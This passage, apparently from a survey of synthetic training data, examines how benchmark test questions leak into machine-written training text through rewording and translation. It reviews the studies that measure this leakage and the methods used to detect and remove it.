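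Some evidence from pretraining supports varying the prompts. DatologyAI reports that rewrites in a single style help less and less as training continues, while a mix of strategies keeps helping. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports a similar benefit in fine-tuning. For models trained to recognise what a user wants from a message, varying the style of the examples helped more than varying their topics. Restyling finished text made it 4.7% more useful, but asking the generator for different styles from the start worked better.

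Keeping human text in the mix has the best evidence from pretraining. Niklaus and colleagues compared corpora made only of rewrites with corpora that were half original pages:

| Kind of rewrite | Rewrites only | Half original pages |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Original pages helped every format, though for maths problems the difference is too small to mean much. The researchers attribute the consistent gains on tests of everyday common sense to the greater variety of human language.

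However, benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much human text is needed to preserve a human style. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, using rewrites by SmolLM2, scores peaked between 60% and 80%. At a 70% share, the stock phrase that people use once per 10,000 words would appear about 21 times per 10,000 words.

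## Test questions that leak through rewritten or translated text

Most of the evidence on machine text comes from benchmark scores, which mean little if the training text contained the test questions. Machine text makes this benchmark contamination harder to detect, because a question can be reworded or translated without changing its answer.

### The usual check

Developers normally look for exact overlap. A program lists every run of, say, ten words or tokens in each test question and flags any training document that contains one of those runs. Tao and colleagues used runs of 13 words and discarded every generated textbook with even one match. This removed 579 books, about 0.07% of the corpus.

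Take this invented question, which has 25 words and therefore 16 runs of ten:

> A baker sells 48 rye loaves on Friday and half as many on Saturday. How many loaves does she sell on the two days together?

A generator might reword it:

> On Friday a bakery's customers bought 48 loaves of rye bread. Saturday's sales were 50% lower. What was the total for both days?

Or translate it into German:

> Eine Bäckerin verkauft am Freitag 48 Roggenbrote und am Samstag halb so viele. Wie viele Brote verkauft sie an beiden Tagen zusammen?

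All three versions have the answer 72. But the two English versions share no run of words longer than "on Friday", and the German version shares only the number 48 with them, so the check misses both copies.

### How test questions get into machine text

The simplest way for test questions to leak is through the source page. People post them on forums and in code repositories, and a generator that rewrites such a page rewords the questions too. An overlap check run only on the rewrites can then miss them. Tao and colleagues also checked the documents their generator drew on, which catches a question while it still has its original wording.

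A generator can also reproduce questions it memorised in its own training. CodeAlpaca is a set of 20,000 programming exercises and other instructions written by an OpenAI model. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the set contains reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including one that asks for the sum of all numbers from 1 to n.

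A generator could produce that exercise without having memorised it, since any large set of beginners' exercises will include it. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) reports widespread similarity between synthetic code datasets and public tests. It leaves open whether this happened because generators had covered most of a small space of possible problems or because developers had put test problems in their prompts as examples. The first explanation becomes more plausible as datasets grow. *K2-Horizon* describes 259 million synthesised programming tasks, and some of those will match simple test problems even if the generator never saw the test.

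Test questions can also leak through translation. A translated corpus contains any that were on the English pages, and crawlers can collect the translated tests that researchers publish.

A model can benefit from leaked test questions that don't appear in its training text in any form. *Data Laundering* (2024) describes a teacher model trained on test questions and a student trained to imitate the teacher on legitimate data. The student still scored above chance on the test, and searching its training questions would not have revealed why.

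### The first experiments

Yang and colleagues used a language model to reword test questions, repeating the process whenever a detector still matched the result to the original. They then trained Llama 2 models on the reworded tests. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. Training on a Chinese translation of the MMLU questions and options produced a score of 80.9% on the English test. These results are close to the worst case, because the MMLU models were trained on the test 16 times.

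The researchers also compared detectors on pairs of MMLU questions, half real rewordings and half random. The ten-word check found none of the reworded or translated questions. An embedding search, which compares texts by meaning, worked well in five of six cases but failed on reworded US history questions. Questions resemble each other much more in some subjects than in others, so no single similarity threshold works for every subject. The best method used an embedding search to find the closest training texts for each test question and then had GPT-4 judge each pair. However, random pairs are easy to reject, and a real corpus contains many more near misses.

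Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, tested whether a leak in one language raises scores in another. They translated three English tests into seven languages, trained two models on one translated test at a time for 36 passes, and tested them in English. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B, as percentages of correct answers:

| Language of the leaked test | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | MathQA |
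|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 63.8 | 60.8 | 42.0 |
| English | 98.0 | 91.6 | 97.8 |
| Spanish | 80.6 | 73.3 | 94.0 |
| German | 65.3 | 61.2 | 88.2 |
| Chinese | 71.1 | 56.2 | 86.6 |
| Korean | 68.1 | 46.2 | 81.7 |

The MMLU gains ranged from 1 to 17 points, though the paper describes them as a consistent 5% to 10%. MathQA gained most, probably because its answer options are mostly numbers, which look the same in every language. Some ARC scores fell, which the researchers attribute to poor translation.

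Existing detectors, which look for memorised wording, were nearly useless here. One tests whether a model assigns the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. It flagged one of the 42 models trained on translations, fewer than the roughly two expected by chance.

Yao and colleagues proposed replacing the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. This makes the test easier for a model that understands the questions, but confuses one that has memorised the answers as correct. The clean Llama's MMLU score rose from 63.8% to 90.1%, while the score of the model trained on the Spanish version fell from 80.6% to 62.8%. Among public models, the researchers suspected Microsoft's Phi-2 of contamination because its score rose by only 1.2 points. But Phi-2 had scored 23.8% on the original four-option questions, no better than guessing,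 so it may instead have failed to handle the format. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) looks for signs of a leak by comparing a model's answers to the same questions in different languages.

### Soft contamination

Both teams planted the leaks in their training experiments, although Yang and colleagues also looked for existing leaks in real datasets. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for existing leaks on a larger scale in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all its post-training data for semantic duplicates, meaning texts that don't repeat a test question's wording but would still teach a model to solve it. They used an embedding search to find candidates and language models to judge them.

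They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The MBPP result isn't surprising, because thousands of programmers have written functions for tasks like flattening a nested list. The CodeForces figure is less certain. The team checked up to 500 candidates per problem, so even a low error rate could give a problem a false duplicate. The first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in a hand-labelled sample, though a second model reviewed the pairs it accepted. The figure could also be too low, because the team searched only 1% of the pretraining data and the rest surely contains more real duplicates.

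When the researchers ran the overlap filters that leading developers describe, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates or 0.3% of the MBPP ones. Exact copies can slip through too. About half of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error Olmo 3's developers have since fixed.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples. In the contaminated version, 500 of these were semantic duplicates of questions from one half of MuSR, a reasoning test. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than clean ones on the other half, whose questions they had never seen in any form.

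The researchers call this a realistic dose, which is only partly true. They estimated it from MBPP, where 40% of the most similar 0.1% of training texts were duplicates:

0.40 × 0.001 = 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts for each question

But they found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched, so the level of contamination they tested is more realistic for beginners' programming tasks than for MuSR. Ten passes of fine-tuning also expose a model to each question far more intensively than pretraining usually does. For Olmo, more than half of the gap comes from a 6.4-point drop in the clean model's score between the fifth and tenth passes.

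### What an overlap audit can establish

Niklaus and colleagues checked their rephrased web pages for ten-token overlaps with their benchmarks. The worst case was tutorials written by Llama 3.2, where they flagged 5,991 of 10,546,863 documents, or 0.057%. On average, they flagged 735 documents per billion tokens of rewrites, compared with 841 for the original pages. They cite this as evidence that leakage doesn't explain their higher scores.

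The audit makes word-for-word copying an unlikely explanation, but it is much weaker evidence against reworded questions. Rewriting breaks up exact runs of words even when it keeps the question, so the count could fall from 841 to 735 without any test question disappearing. The number of real copies found this way is therefore a lower bound. A small percentage of documents isn't reassuring on its own either, since 5,991 documents could hold a test the size of HumanEval 36 times over.

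Some matches are also false alarms. Yang and colleagues describe two unrelated algebra questions that match only because both offer the same four combinations of "true" and "false". Such false alarms make it hard to interpret the highest count in the audit, about 1,900 matches per billion tokens for ReWire. ReWire's generator may have reproduced memorized test questions, but ordinary household instructions could also match the everyday questions in HellaSwag and PIQA, which account for three-quarters of the flagged matches.

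*CHIMERA* (2026), which presents a synthetic reasoning dataset, similarly treats near-zero overlap with two tests as a sign that contamination is unlikely to explain its gains. If the generator had been trained on those tests, it could have written close versions of the questions without any overlap in wording.

### Leakage or learning?

One MMLU question is about which meat is in a traditional Reuben sandwich (corned beef). The FLAN collection contains a short description of the sandwich followed by nearly the same question, and Yang and colleagues count this as a reworded test question. But a model trained on text about Reuben sandwiches should be able to answer it correctly. Removing every such passage would protect the test but leave the model with less general knowledge.

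It is more useful to ask how far the improvement extends. In an idealised case, the pattern would be:

| What the model learned | Original questions | Reworded questions | New questions of the same type | Other tests of the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wording | Better | No change | No change | No change |
| The questions and their answers | Better | Better | No change | No change |
| The format and typical problems | Better | Better | Better | No change |
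| The skill | Better | Better | Better | Better |

The first two rows show leakage. The third is borderline, and it misleads only people who take the score as a measure of general ability.

Comparing original questions with reworded ones detects only the first row. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, fine-tuned four models on the public wording of a hundred maths questions. The models gained 25 points on that wording and 19 on rewordings they had never seen, so the comparison missed about three-quarters of the leak. (The uncertainty is large, with an interval from half to all of it.)

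Newly written questions detect this kind of leak better than reworded ones. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) reanalysed Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. For models trained on a reworded test, comparing scores on the original and reworded questions did not reveal the contamination. But the models scored 33 points higher on the reworded questions than on new ones, after adjusting for difficulty. Two models trained only on a benchmark's official training questions showed no such gap, so legitimate practice did not produce a false positive.

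Xiao and Cheng also found that the ranking of 47 public models barely changed when they were scored on reworded questions (correlation 0.997) or new ones (0.972). A leaderboard can therefore have inflated scores and still rank models in roughly the right order. However, these models date from 2024 or earlier, and scores may not be inflated equally for developers who now use very different amounts of machine text.

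The MuSR results fit the third row, since scores rose on unseen questions but not on a related detective test. But that test was hard enough that Olmo scored near chance, so the test could hardly have revealed a broader gain. Training on MBPP duplicates also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like learning to program.

### Checks that help

An embedding search followed by a model judge is the best available way to find reworded questions in a corpus, and it is feasible despite the computation it requires. Spiesberger and colleagues processed 260 gigabytes in about two days on eight GPUs. At that rate, and at four bytes per token, a corpus of 22 trillion tokens would take about 130,000 GPU-hours, a little over a third of the GPU-hours used to generate ReWire. A developer who plans to generate text can avoid much of this computation by searching the source pages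 and prompts first. If the developer also records which page each rewrite or translation came from, they can remove a contaminated page along with everything generated from it.

Newly written tests make the search unnecessary, as long as nobody publishes the questions before the model's training data is complete. Opoku and Banahene cite GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on it than on GSM8K, and others scored about the same. For models trained on translations, native speakers should write the new questions, as they did for the Indonesian test COPAL-ID. Such a test has no English original that could have leaked, and it avoids the bias of translated tests towards English subject matter.

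The most direct way to measure a leak's effect is to train one model with the suspect text and another without it. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) removed overlapping material from both the tests and the training text. Removing the overlapping test questions barely changed the advantage of the data filter it studied, which went from 3.11 to 3.16 points. Like the decontamination test by Idahl and colleagues, this removal was based on exact overlap, so reworded questions could have remained.

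A better experiment would remove everything that an embedding search and a judge identify, and replace it with the same amount of similar but harmless text. It would need to compare two separate models, because comparing leaked and unleaked questions within one model can hide nearly the whole effect. Before Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo on exact copies of half of MuSR, it scored 66.0%. Afterward, it scored 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the other, a difference of only 0.6 points.
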